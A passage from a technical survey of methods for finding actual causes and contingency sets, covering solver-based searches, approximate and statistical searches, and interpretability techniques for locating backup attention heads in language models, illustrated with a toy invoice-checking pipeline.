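The answer is 2, which can be reached by turning off A and B. To find the next joint cause, the auditor adds the constraint a + b ≥ 1, which forbids turning off both, and the solver returns A and C. When the auditor also adds a + c ≥ 1, no solution is left, so the list of joint causes is complete.

Finding the smallest contingency set for one specific component takes more care. If the auditor forces the formatter off and minimises the rest, the solver returns {A, B, D} or {A, C, D}, which makes the formatter look like part of a cause. The program needs two copies of the pipeline that share every switch except the formatter's. In one copy the formatter is on and the pipeline stops the invoice, and in the other the formatter is off and the company pays. No setting of the shared switches satisfies both conditions, so the formatter has no contingency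 set.

*From Checking to Inference* (Ibrahim and Pretschner, 2020) gives such a translation for the modified definition. Each variable outside the candidate group either follows its equation or keeps its actual value, the candidates are free to change, and the outcome must not occur. The solver minimises the number of candidates that change. The paper also gives a version for MaxSAT solvers, which work on logical formulas and may break some clauses for a penalty. In that version, each candidate that doesn't keep its actual value adds a penalty of one. An earlier method, from *Efficiently Checking Actual Causality with SAT Solving* (2019), had to list every solution of a formula to check that a cause was minimal, which could be very slow. With the newer versions, Ibrahim and Pretschner checked candidates in models of more than 8,000 variables in seconds, and found causes in minutes when no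 candidate was given.

Their method for finding causes without a candidate wrongly assumes that a variable mentioned in the outcome can't be part of a cause. *Reasoning About Actual Causality in Answer Set Programming* (Özcan, Alrajeh and Craven, 2025) gives a case with three causes where the method finds none. The paper's tool uses answer set programming, in which the user writes rules describing what counts as a solution and the solver lists everything that fits. One rule lets each candidate change or not, another lets each remaining variable be held fixed or not, and a constraint rejects any result in which the outcome still occurs. A stated preference then discards solutions that change variables unnecessarily, and after that those that hold variables fixed unnecessarily.

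The tool answered 500 queries about given candidate causes, on 37 models with up to about 8,000 variables, in under ten seconds each. The 2019 method failed on 22 of the same queries, mostly because it ran out of memory, and its two slowest successful queries took more than 50 minutes. Listing all the causes of an outcome from scratch took longer, but the tool completed all 187 such queries within a ten-minute limit.

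Those speeds are impressive, but the queries were easier than the size of the models suggests. In 421 of the 500 queries, the candidate had at most three members. The tool also starts by discarding every variable that doesn't lie between the candidate and the outcome, which cut some models from about 8,000 variables to about 700. An auditor can take the same step before any search.

The papers on these tools use "contingency set" to mean a witness, so the set's size doesn't count changed components. Özcan and colleagues' tool returns witnesses that are minimal but not always the smallest. Strobel and colleagues suggest computing a degree of responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the size of the smallest witness. In the ordinary invoice pipeline, {A, B} needs no witness and would score 1, but counting changed components gives A and B a degree of 1/2 each. In the pipeline that halts early,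 the rule check needs one held variable and would score 1/2, but its degree is 1.

Integer programs are hard because their variables must be whole numbers. Allowing fractions makes the problem easy, but the answer may be meaningless, such as deleting half a database row. *A Unified Approach for Resilience and Causal Responsibility with Integer Linear Programming* (2022) uses a single encoding for all database queries and shows when the fractional version is certain to give whole numbers anyway. For those queries, an ordinary solver is guaranteed to finish in polynomial time.

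### Ruling out many combinations at once

Solvers that work on formulas do badly when part of the pipeline is a neural network. Strobel and colleagues adapted Ibrahim and Pretschner's integer program to a ten-variable model feeding a network. The program took a median of 12.4 seconds when the network had 96 hidden units, but every run exceeded the three-minute limit when it had 480.

Their own algorithm uses branch and bound, which works on ranges instead of single values. In the loan example, the applicant scores 0.66 and the bank treats 0.5 or more as high risk. Take high income as the candidate cause:

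1. Change high income to "no". Each of the other four features may either recompute or stay as it was, which makes 16 combinations.
2. Work out a range for each feature. Expenses would recompute to low but were actually high, so their value lies between 0 and 1. The same uncertainty carries over to cashflow and then to unsecured exposure.
3. Push these ranges through the network. The score must lie between 0.08 and 1.00. Some of that range is below 0.5 and some above, so this settles nothing.
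4. Split the combinations into those that hold cashflow at its actual value and those that let it recompute. Neither half is settled, so split each again by what happens to expenses.
5. In all four quarters the whole range is at or above 0.5. The applicant stays high-risk in all 16 combinations, and high income alone is not a cause.

That took seven range calculations in place of 16 runs of the network. A range calculation takes more computation than a run, and in the worst case the algorithm visits about twice as many states as the exhaustive search, so it saves computation only when it can discard large blocks early. In tests on randomly generated models, it usually could. Both methods in the table list every minimal cause. Each run had a limit of 180 seconds, and there were nine runs for each size.

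| Variables | Exhaustive search, median | Branch and bound, median |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 92.0 s | 5.8 s |
| 22 | Every run timed out | 6.7 s |
| 28 | Every run timed out | 34.5 s |
| 30 | Every run timed out | 122.3 s (a third of runs timed out) |
| 34 | Every run timed out | Every run timed out |

Twenty-eight variables are enough for many business pipelines if the auditor divides the pipelines coarsely. Özcan and colleagues handled 8,000, but on very different models. Their models consist of logical formulas, while the random models feed a neural network and can each have thousands of minimal causes. No algorithm can list that many causes quickly.

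An auditor can search larger models by looking only for small causes. With a cap of eight members, the algorithm finished almost every run up to 38 variables, and one run in nine at 56. How many causes the cap misses depends on the pipeline. In the random models that the uncapped search completed, only 59.4% of the minimal causes had eight members or fewer, and 0.5% were single variables. Real pipelines probably have smaller causes, since engineers rarely build eight independent backups on purpose, but an auditor can't assume the same of a trained network.

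All of these tools work with two-valued variables. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) presents an algorithm that lists every actual cause in any model without loops, and the computation needed to check a candidate doesn't grow with the number of alternative settings. That should help with thresholds and sampling settings, which rarely have a natural "off" value.

### Why deleting members one at a time can mislead

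One quick way to find a contingency set is to switch off everything except the component under test, then restore the other parts one by one, leaving each one on if the outcome still depends on the component. This takes only a couple of runs per part and always produces a minimal set, though not necessarily a smallest one.

Suppose the company adds a second comparator, E, which sets the reader's figure beside the purchase order. The pipeline now stops the invoice if

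A ∨ (B ∧ C) ∨ (B ∧ E)

The auditor can make the stop depend on the rule check, A, by switching off either the reader, B, which disables both comparators, or the comparators themselves, C and E. So {B} and {C, E} are both minimal contingency sets for A. The first gives the correct degree of responsibility, 1/2, and the second gives 1/3.

Which of them the shortcut finds depends on the order in which the auditor restores the parts:

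| Order of restoring | What happens | Final set | Degree reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, C, D, E | B can come back because both comparators are off. After that, neither comparator can. | {C, E} | 1/3 |
| C, D, E, B | Both comparators can come back because the reader is off. After that, the reader can't. | {B} | 1/2 |

An auditor who restores parts in pipeline order will restore the reader before the comparators and get the wrong answer every time. The error grows with the number of parts that share the reader. With ten comparators, the shortcut could give 1/11 instead of 1/2.

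It helps to repeat the shortcut in several random orders and keep the smallest result. In this example, a random order fails if it switches the reader back on before either comparator, which happens one time in three, so five attempts would all fail less than once in 200 tries. There is no general rule for how many attempts are enough. The shortcut also needs a valid set to start from. Switching off everything except the reader does not provide one, because the company then pays whether or not the reader is on, leaving no dependence to preserve.

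Starting with an empty set and adding components one at a time has a different problem. Here the invoice stays stopped whichever single component is switched off, so the natural rule of switching off the component with the largest effect first gives the auditor no basis for choosing.

### Approximate search

Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles (2025), in *Searching for actual causes*, get around this by scoring how close each change comes to ending the outcome, as well as checking whether it does. Their algorithm is a beam search. It tries each change on its own, keeps the few with the best scores (the number kept is the beam width), extends each by one more change or one more held variable, and repeats. It only needs a way to find out what a given change would do, so it also works on systems that nobody can write as equations.

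For the original invoice pipeline, the score might be the number of routes still able to stop the invoice. Switching off A, B or C leaves one route, while switching off D leaves two. A beam of width three keeps A, B and C, and the next round finds both joint causes. A beam of width one keeps only one of the three. If it keeps B, the search finds {A, B} but never tries A with C. The auditor would then report that the comparator has no contingency set and played no part in stopping the invoice.

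So the method is not guaranteed to find every cause, and the causes it reports may not be minimal. If the search misses a small cause, it can later report larger groups that contain it, as happened in some of Reyd and colleagues' tests. In exchange, the amount of computation grows roughly with the cube of the number of variables instead of exponentially.

They tested it on a model of several attackers trying to steal a computer's master key. Wider beams found more of the causes but took longer. Results varied so much between cases that the F1 score, which combines the share of causes found with the share of answers that were correct, ranged from 0 to 1 at almost every setting. When the task was to find only a smallest cause, narrow beams ran faster than Ibrahim and Pretschner's integer program but often failed. Beams wide enough to be reliable were usually slower than the integer program.

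A variant that uses the structure of the model did much better. It first searches only the variables that feed directly into the outcome, then works backwards by replacing the causes it finds with their direct inputs. It always found a smallest cause, and did so faster than the integer program. The test favored this variant, though, because a smallest cause in this model always lies one step from the outcome. The score also relied on knowing how the attack works, which Reyd and colleagues admit is unrealistic.

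A search like this is still useful to an auditor, because any contingency set it finds is real if reruns confirm it. When the search finds none for a component, that component remains undecided, just as after a single ablation.

### Outcomes that vary from run to run

Everything so far assumes that the same settings always give the same result. This is often false for a pipeline with a language model, because the model's output is partly random. The outcome might then disappear by chance during an ablation, making the ablation seem responsible.

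The cleanest remedy is to remove the randomness. Reyd and colleagues recommend building the model, where possible, so that chance enters only through the exogenous variables, which the context fixes. In software, that means recording the random seeds of the disputed run and reusing them in every ablation. Each component should have its own seed, because otherwise switching off one component also changes the random numbers that later components receive.

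If the seeds are lost, the auditor has to repeat each ablation and decide how rare the outcome must become before it counts as ended. In their noisy tests, Reyd and colleagues ran each change 20 times and counted the outcome as ended if it occurred in less than 30% of runs. They also tried assigning more runs where results were close, which worked about as well as using a fixed number of runs, and slightly worse on the largest model. They recommend using spare computing time to widen the beam before adding repetitions.

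Chance results are a much bigger problem in a large search. Suppose an auditor tests all 10,296 pairs of heads, none of which has any effect, and accepts a result if luck alone would produce it no more than 5% of the time. About 515 pairs will look like joint causes. An auditor who reports the most striking of these will be reporting a chance result that looks convincing.

The standard correction is to divide the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, but this can hide real effects. For example, an invoice pipeline with 144 components might wrongly pay 10% of the time even when nothing is off. The auditor runs each pair 20 times and counts the payments.

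| Rule for accepting a pair | Expected false alarms among 10,296 ineffective pairs | Chance of accepting a pair that raises payments to 40% |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5 payments in 20 runs | 445 | 95% |
| At least 11 payments in 20 runs | 0.007 | 13% |
| At least 5 in 20, four times over with fresh runs | 0.04 | 81% |

The strict rule in the second row meets the corrected standard but misses most of the pairs with a moderate effect. Retesting also meets the standard and keeps most of those pairs. Only the pairs that pass one batch go on to the next, so if nearly all the pairs are ineffective, the last three batches together add fewer than 10,000 runs to the first batch's 205,920. The retests must use new runs, because a pair that passed the first batch by chance would keep that advantage if the same results were counted again.

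The choice among the three rules matters little when single pairs reliably end the outcome. A pair that makes the company pay 90% of the time will almost always pass whichever rule is used.

### Reporting a search that stopped early

Most searches of a large system end because time runs out. An incomplete search is still worth reporting because it bounds the degree of responsibility. A confirmed contingency set with m members means that the smallest has at most m, so the degree is at least 1/(m + 1). If the auditor has tried every set of up to k members and none works, the smallest has at least k + 1, so the degree is at most 1/(k + 2).

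| What the search found | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|
| A set of four works; smaller sizes not fully searched | At least 1/5 |
| No set of up to two members works; larger sizes not searched | At most 1/4, and possibly 0 |
| Both of the above | 1/4 or 1/5 |
| No set of any size works | 0 |

Only the last row justifies calling a component irrelevant. For example, an auditor who has ablated every pair of heads in GPT-2 small has tried every contingency set with one member. If a head belongs to no successful pair and isn't a but-for cause, the auditor can report only that its responsibility is at most 1/3.

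The report should also give the number of groups run at each size, any components left out of the search and why, and whether the search was exhaustive up to that size. A beam search that stopped at groups of five doesn't support an upper limit, because it also skipped most of the smaller groups. For random outcomes, the limits are only as reliable as the tests behind them. The upper limit is weaker because it requires that the tests missed no real effect among thousands of groups, while the lower limit depends on a single set that anyone can rerun.

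## Finding hidden backups in large networks

Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model, has 1,024 attention heads, so trying every group of three at one run per second would take more than five years. Faster methods either need a list of components already known to matter or may miss something. Most of them also return a ranking of components, which an auditor still has to turn into a contingency set.

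### Removing the known part first

*Conditional Co-Ablation* starts from a primary set, S, which is a group of components that the analyst already believes produce the behaviour. For every other component u, it measures the effect of ablating u twice, once with S in place and once with S removed. If z is the model's list of logits, the two effects are:

δ(u) = z(nothing off) − z(u off)

δ(u | S) = z(S off) − z(S and u off)

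The score is the growth from one to the other:

score(u) = E(δ(u | S)) − E(δ(u))

E is the variance of the change in the logits across the vocabulary, with each word weighted by the probability the intact model gave it, averaged over the prompts. Adding the same amount to every logit changes neither the model's predictions nor E.

In the invoice pipeline, an ablation's effect is 1 if it lets the payment through and 0 if it doesn't. The scores then depend heavily on what the analyst removes first.

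| Primary set removed | Invoice still stopped? | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Score of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | Yes | 1 | | 0 | 0 |
| D | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| A and C | No | | 0 | | 0 |

Removing the rule check, A, exposes both parts of its backup, but removing the formatter, D, exposes nothing because D had no backup. In the last row, too much is removed. The company already pays, so the reader can no longer affect the outcome.

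A score of 1 in this table also identifies a contingency set, such as {A} for B. One scan with the primary set removed therefore tests whether that set is a contingency set for each of the other components.

The analyst needs the second scan because of the proof already described: in the intact model, a fully dormant backup looks the same as a disconnected head. In the proof's example, the output is

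z = base + [q + (1 − q)b] · w

where q is 1 while the primary set works and 0 once it is gone, b is the backup's activity (1 when on), and w is the push towards the right answer. While q = 1, the value of b makes no difference. Once q = 0, removing the backup loses w.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* also proves that δ(u | S) − δ(u) is the sum of the interactions of every order between u and members of S. Two scans are enough to measure this sum, but interactions with opposite signs can cancel. With A and C removed, the reader's interactions are 1 with A, 0 with C and −1 with both, so its score in the last row is 0.

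### How well conditional co-ablation works

The main test used GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit. Its three name movers were the primary set, and its eight documented backups were the heads to find. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head.

| Basis of the ranking | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Single ablation in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | 0.665 |
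| Ablation with the primary set already off | 0.758 |
| Growth between the two states | 0.941 |
| Growth, estimated from gradients | 0.938 |
| Growth, with matched wrong heads as the primary set | About 0.40 |
| How closely a head's activity tracks the primaries', nothing ablated | 0.93 |

The wrong heads were the 16 trios, out of 5,000 random ones, that best matched the real primaries in depth, damage to the margin and overall change in the output. With these trios removed, the method did worse than chance at finding the backups, so its success depends on which heads are missing and not merely on the model being damaged.

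The 0.93 in the last row suggests that real backups are easier to spot than the perfectly dormant one in the proof, which weakens the argument that an analyst must intervene. The result is consistent with the proof, which covers only scores that treat each component separately, because this score compares a head's activity with the primaries'.

Despite an AUC of 0.941, the ranking places only four of the eight documented backups in its top eight, and six in its top 20. Some of the other high-ranked heads may be real backups that nobody had labelled. The researchers removed the primaries and froze the top eight heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that these heads couldn't compensate. Freezing them reduced the margin by another 0.90, compared with 0.57 for freezing the documented backups and 0.27 for freezing random heads.

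The method's main limitation is that the analyst has to supply the primary set. The set can be incomplete, since a single name mover gives an AUC of 0.94. Including unrelated components does more harm. Adding one unrelated head to the three name movers lowers the AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowers it to 0.74. It is therefore better to start with a few components that clearly matter than with a long list of possible ones. Restoring components one at a time in a corrupted run can produce such a list, and doing so put two of the three name movers at the top of the ranking.

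Outside this circuit, the evidence is weaker. Across twelve tests covering four kinds of head in GPT-2 small, the score's average rank correlation with the repair each head performed was only 0.123. On eight other models, the researchers removed four induction heads (which continue repeated sequences) and then ten more heads chosen by each method. Removing the heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did more damage than removing random heads on every model. Averaged over model families, it did 6.70 times as much damage, but a gradient method that used only the intact model averaged 6.86 times.

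Ranking GPT-2 small's other 141 heads takes 283 ablation runs over the prompts, or about six seconds on one graphics processor. The same ranking for Llama-3.1-8B takes six minutes.

A high score doesn't make the primary set a contingency set. With the three name movers removed, the margin is 2.29, and ablating one documented backup lowers it by about 0.10 on average, compared with 0.05 in the intact model. "Mary" still scores higher than "John" on a typical prompt, so the yes-or-no outcome doesn't yet depend on that backup.

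### Averaging over sets and witnesses

When nobody knows where to start, another option is to sample many groups of components and see which members keep turning up in damaging ones. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, combine this with witnesses, the components that an experimenter holds at their actual values. Take a clean prompt a, a corrupted prompt a′, a set M to patch, and a set W of witnesses downstream of M. The effect of M is:

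NIE(M; W) = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′), W(a))

M takes its values from the corrupted prompt, W keeps its values from the clean one, and everything else recomputes. This is the same operation as in the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, which changes one group and freezes another. The witness-integrated set effect, or WISE, is the average over random draws of both sets:

WISE = 𝔼[NIE(M; W)]

(The same average works for denoising, or for a blend of the two directions.) To score one component, the sampler compares sets that contain it with sets of the same size that don't, then averages over sizes. Matching sizes matters because larger sets do more damage whoever is in them. For the invoice, using every possible set and no witnesses, the scores are:

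| Size of set | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 | −2/3 |
| 3 | 1 | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Average | 5/9 | −1/9 | −1/9 | −1/3 |

The scores rank the components correctly, with the rule check first and the formatter last, but they give no cut-off between causes and irrelevant components. The reader and the comparator, which are causes, have negative scores, and so does the formatter, which is irrelevant. An irrelevant component's score need not be zero, because the component takes up a place that a relevant one could have filled.

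Sampling enough sets for every component is slow in a large model. *Slaying the Hydra* therefore introduces JuntaLearner, which learns which sets are worth testing:

1. Give every component the same starting weight.
2. Draw several sets of size k by adding random noise to the weights and taking the k largest. For each set, pick witnesses at random from the components downstream, or use none.
3. Patch each set, hold its witnesses, and measure the effect on the same batch of prompt pairs.
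4. Raise the weights of components that increase the effect and lower the others. The sets are all-or-nothing when the model runs, but the update treats membership as a matter of degree so that it can use gradients.
5. Reduce k once the leading components stop changing or the steps for that size run out. For Llama-3.1-8B, k falls from 142 to 71, 43, 21 and finally 7.
6. Rank the components by the gradients recorded along the way, scaled so that no single step dominates.

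Large early sets can contain a primary and its backup together, and the smaller sets later help to tell useful members from passengers.

The rankings were tested on five tasks in each of three models: GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. "Removal" is the damage from patching the top-ranked heads, as a share of the damage from patching all heads. "Retention" is how much of the behaviour remains when only the top-ranked heads stay clean. "Specificity" is removal minus the average damage to the model's other tasks. Each score is an average over circuit sizes that gives small circuits more weight, and the maximum is 1.

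| Method | Removal | Retention | Specificity | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each case | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 24 to 76 settings tried for each model and task |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 | Fixed number of steps, however many heads; up to 16 minutes on Llama's slowest task |
| Exact patching, one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 | One run per head and prompt pair; 97 minutes on the same task |
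| Exact patching, ignoring the sign of the effect | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 | The same |
| Edge attribution patching (a gradient estimate) | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 | A few passes per prompt pair, however many heads |

The top row reports the same scores used to pick its best settings, so the second row is the fairer comparison. There, JuntaLearner barely beats patching one head at a time. Keeping the sign of the effect makes a much bigger difference than testing heads in sets. JuntaLearner's practical advantage is speed on large models, but on the two smaller ones it takes two to eight times as long as exact patching.

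The training objective also affects which set a method finds. Matryoshka Attribution, a rival method that learns by patching everything outside a set, had the best worst-case retention but did less well on removal and specificity. Removal matters most to an auditor looking for backups, because a circuit can retain a behaviour perfectly even if its backups haven't been found.

### Why the backups scored higher than the primaries

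*Slaying the Hydra* illustrates the value of witnesses with the indirect-object circuit, where using them reverses the ranking of the primary and backup name movers. Without witnesses, patching the backups has an effect of 0.74 and patching the primaries only 0.14. With witnesses, the effect is 0.60 for the backups and 1.16 for the primaries. The primaries' low score without witnesses is familiar, but the backups' 0.74 is surprising because other studies found that these heads have almost no effect.

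This is partly because the near-zero figures are for single heads. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, zeroing all eight backups together caused a drop of 0.30. The backups are also partly active in the intact model.

The order of the layers probably matters too, because a head can respond only to changes in earlier layers. Two of the three primaries are in layer 9 and the backups are in layers 9 to 11, so many backups can make up for a missing primary, but those two primaries can't do the same for a backup. Single ablation therefore hides more of the primaries' contribution than of the backups'. Witnesses stop the later heads from responding, which would explain why the primaries gain so much.

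That still leaves a gap between 0.30 and 0.74. One experiment set the heads to zero, and the other gave them the values they take when a third name replaces the second "John". This difference in replacement values probably accounts for much of the gap, though nobody has reported both measurements on the same prompts. When the heads are set to zero, the two groups are almost tied (0.30 for the backups and 0.28 for the primaries), so the circuit doesn't always show a large reversal.

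Witnesses were also less useful in the benchmark than this example suggests. None of JuntaLearner's three default settings holds any witnesses, so the results in the second row come from sampling sets alone. Holding every eligible witness lowered all three scores on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen3-1.7B, it raised specificity but lowered removal and retention.

Most of these differences are small compared with their uncertainty. The falls on GPT-2 and Llama were 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations, and only the fall in Qwen's retention exceeded two standard deviations. The benchmark also lets every backup respond when it scores a ranking. A method trained with backups frozen will favour heads that matter only while the backups can't respond, and removing those heads in the benchmark may do little. The result is a good reason not to use witnesses to find a set whose removal breaks a behaviour,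 but it doesn't show that witnesses misidentify what produced the behaviour.

### Looking for a set directly

Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, skip the ranking and search for a group. Each component i has a mask mᵢ, which is 1 if the experimenter patches it and 0 otherwise. The task is to choose at most K components with the greatest joint effect, ℓ:

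maximise ℓ(m), subject to Σ mᵢ ≤ K

To avoid testing every group, the algorithm first allows fractional masks. A component's output becomes

(1 − mᵢ) × its recomputed value + mᵢ × its value on the other prompt

so the search can follow gradients. A penalty then pushes each mask towards 0 or 1, and the algorithm stops when the group is small enough.

One example concerns gender bias. The prompt is "The technician told the customer that she", and the patched values come from the same sentence ending in "he". The test measures how far patching shifts the balance between the continuations "had completed the repair", where "she" is the technician, and "could pay with cash", where "she" is the customer. On GPT-2 medium, with a dataset of such sentences, the method ran 229 times as fast as a greedy search that adds one component at a time, and did nearly as well. It also ran 1.76 times as fast as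 picking the components with the highest individual scores, and found better groups.

Yan and colleagues note that the algorithm can instead look for the smallest group that reaches a chosen target, which is closest to what an auditor needs. Suppose the target is a changed answer on a particular prompt. If the group changes the answer and no smaller part of it does, the group is a joint cause, and for each member, the other members form a contingency set. But a gradient-based search may not find the smallest group, and a group chosen for its average effect over a dataset may not change the answer in the disputed case.

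### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, approach the problem through the logic of the circuit. They treat the places where signals meet as three kinds of gate. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs only one, and an ADDER sums them. As *Conditional Co-Ablation* notes, standard methods can miss redundant, OR-like paths, and Chen and colleagues recover them by combining noising with denoising. For a gate with two inputs, the two tests give a different pattern each time:

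| Gate | Corrupt one input, leave the other clean | Restore one input, leave the other corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Output changes | No change |
| OR | No change | Output changes |
| ADDER | Output changes | Output changes |

A simple gate's label nearly determines the contingency set of each input. For an OR gate, the contingency set is the other input. Each input to an AND gate is a but-for cause, so its contingency set is empty. For an ADDER, the contingency set depends on the threshold that turns the sum into a yes or no.

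Backups are harder to find when gates are in sequence. Both tests miss the document reader because its AND gate feeds an OR gate, but an auditor can find it by working backwards one gate at a time. Turning off the reader removes the comparator's flag, even though the invoice stays stopped, so measuring the flag reveals the reader's effect.

Some relationships in a trained network don't fit the scheme. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* found that removing the S-inhibition head L8H6 halves the harm done by the negative name mover L10H7, from 1.25 to 0.62. In the two tests, L10H7 looks like a head that needs a partner to help, but it needs one to do harm, and neither an AND nor an OR label describes that.

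### Parts that can go in any combination

Researchers usually check a circuit by ablating everything outside it at once. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) require the output to stay the same when they remove any combination of the unimportant components, fully or partially. Suppose two components push the answer equally in opposite directions. Removing both leaves the answer unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so neither is unimportant under this stricter standard.

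The 2005 Halpern-Pearl definition has a similar safeguard, since it requires the outcome to persist under every part of a contingency. But the stricter standard has a different purpose, which is to identify a set of components that is enough to produce the outcome. That set can leave out every backup. In the invoice pipeline, the rule check alone meets the standard, because as long as it stays on, the pipeline stops the invoice whatever happens to the other three components. The reader and the comparator then count as unimportant, just like the formatter.

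Bushnaq and colleagues applied it to a small language model with 67 million parameters. They split the model's weight matrices into 38,912 simple pieces, about 10,000 of which had any effect, and trained a second network to predict which pieces the model needed for each word of text. On average, it needed 205 pieces per word. They couldn't test removing every combination of the others, so they trained with both random removals and removals chosen to do the most damage.

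Randomly removing supposedly unimportant pieces raised the model's prediction error only from 2.71 to 2.84. Removing combinations found by a deliberate search for harmful ones did far more damage. KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical, reached 0.83 after 20 search steps, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. The random tests had given little sign that such combinations existed. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is necessarily desirable, because a deliberate search can add up tiny stray effects from thousands of inactive pieces. Still, an auditor who sees no change after removing a few hundred random combinations has only weak evidence that every combination is safe.

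### Turning a ranking into a contingency set

| Method | What it returns | What is missing for a contingency set |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional co-ablation | A ranking of possible backups | A check that the outcome survives without the primary set and fails without the backup too |
| WISE sampling and JuntaLearner | A ranking | A specific set, tested on the disputed case |
| Multi-component tracing | A group with a large joint effect | A check that the group changes this outcome and that no smaller part of it does |
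| AND, OR and ADDER gates | A circuit with labelled junctions | For a single OR gate, only a rerun; for gates in sequence, a search |
| Removal in any combination | Components that are enough for the output | The backups, which it may leave out |

An average score can differ greatly from the score in a single case. *A11 — Actual Causation (Halpern-Pearl)*, a page from a project on testing claims about circuits, gives the example of a head with an average patching score of 0.5 over 100 inputs. The head might matter moderately for every input, or it might be decisive for half of them and irrelevant to the rest. The page proposes a separate contingency search for each input, but the project hasn't yet written the code. The page's summary of the Halpern-Pearl definition also omits the requirement that the outcome still occur when the contingency alone is applied. Without that requirement, even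 the currency formatter would count as a cause, because the company pays when A, B and D are all off.

An auditor can run such a search for one component, X, with any of these rankings:

1. Choose one prompt and a yes-or-no outcome, such as "the model scored 'Mary' above 'John'".
2. Go down the ranking, skipping X, and switch off one more component at each step.
3. If the outcome fails with X on, restore the component just switched off and go to the next.
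4. Otherwise, test with X off as well. If the outcome now fails, the components switched off so far form a contingency set for X.
5. Restore its members one at a time, in several orders, to remove any that aren't needed. Then check that the outcome also survives when only some of the remaining members are off.

For one head in GPT-2 small, steps 2 to 4 take at most 286 runs, compared with the 477,191 sets of three that an exhaustive search would have to test.

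The search's result can depend on the order in which it switches parts off. With the ranking A, B, C, D from the sampled sets, the search for the document reader switches off the rule check first and finds {A} in two runs. If the comparator came first, switching it off would not change the outcome, so the search would leave it off. Switching off the rule check would then release the payment even with the reader on, so the search would restore the rule check and end without finding a contingency set. Several rankings are therefore worth trying before giving up.

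## Telling the part that acted from the part on standby

A contingency search finds components that could have made a difference, including some that may have done nothing in the actual run. In the invoice pipeline, the search credits the document reader because the stop would depend on it if the rule check were off. That can be true even if no other component ever used the reader's output.

### The invoice pipeline with timing

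One version of the pipeline halts as soon as the rule check (A) flags an invoice. By then the reader (B) may have extracted the invoice's figure, but the comparator (C) never looks at it. The on-off table is the same as when both checks run side by side, so the search still gives the reader and the comparator a degree of responsibility of 1/2 each, even though the rule check caused the stop without them.

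The modified Halpern-Pearl definition doesn't correct this by itself. With only these variables, it still returns the joint causes {A, B} and {A, C}. The auditor also needs F, the variable for the comparator's alarm, which can be 1 only if the rule check has not already halted the pipeline:

F = ¬A ∧ B ∧ C

S = A ∨ F

F was 0 on the day. In each rerun, the auditor can either let F recompute or hold it at 0 in software by discarding any alarm from the comparator.

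| Run | Switched off | Comparator's alarm, F | Invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 0 | Stopped |
| 2 | A | 1, recomputed | Stopped |
| 3 | A | 0, held | Paid |
| 4 | B | 0 | Stopped |
| 5 | A and B | 0 | Paid |

The verdicts under the modified definition follow in three steps:

1. Run 3 changes only A and holds F at its actual value, and the company pays. The rule check is therefore a cause by itself, with a degree of responsibility of 1.
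2. While A is on, the pipeline stops the invoice whatever B, C and F do. Neither the reader nor the comparator is a cause alone, and the two together aren't one either.
3. {A, B} and {A, C} no longer count as joint causes, because A alone is now enough. The reader and the comparator drop out, with a degree of 0.

The updated definition also counts the rule check as a cause and clears the reader and the comparator.

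If the two checks had run side by side, the comparator would have raised the alarm and F would have been 1. Holding F at 1 would keep the invoice stopped even with A off, so A would not be a cause by itself. The recorded value of F therefore distinguishes the two pipelines, even though their on-off tables are identical.

Halpern and Pearl worked out this method on the case of Suzy and Billy. A model with variables only for the two throws and the bottle doesn't distinguish between the throwers, so Halpern and Pearl added a variable for each rock hitting the bottle. The variable for Billy's rock works like F. People argue such a case by pointing out that Suzy's rock hit the bottle and Billy's did not, and Halpern later based the modified definition on this way of arguing.

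### Tracing back from the outcome

In a larger model, it may not be obvious which value to hold. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* automates the choice by working backwards. The algorithm starts from the result that did not happen, here "paid", and finds which combinations of values the equations allow with it. It then builds candidate sets, starting from the outcome and either keeping each variable or replacing it with its direct inputs. It splits each set in every possible way into variables to change and variables to hold, and checks with one look-up whether any change would produce "paid".

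For the timed invoice, the outcome's direct inputs are A (the rule check) and F. Changing A while holding F fixed changes the outcome, and every other set of changes that does so includes A, so the algorithm returns the rule check alone. In the rock-throwing case, it returns Suzy's throw and her rock's hit, which together show the active route.

The method needs complete equations and a lot of memory. On a machine with 32 GB of memory, it finished all 390 random test models, which had up to 15 variables, but it ran out at 16. Each additional on-off variable doubles the number of combinations to store. Fifteen variables are enough for a coarse model of a business pipeline but far too few for a neural network.

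### Why a chain of causes may not reach its end

Mueller warns against confirming a long causal chain one link at a time, using an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking caused the survival, but the boulder did not cause the survival, because the hiker would also have lived without it. Similarly, a smudge on a scan may trigger a cleaning step that makes the reader's figure correct, but the smudge is not why the figure is correct.

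Beckers (2025) gives a numerical version in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*. One component sets the sign of a score, and a later step takes the absolute value. The result depends on the score, and the score depends on the first component, but the result never depends on the first component.

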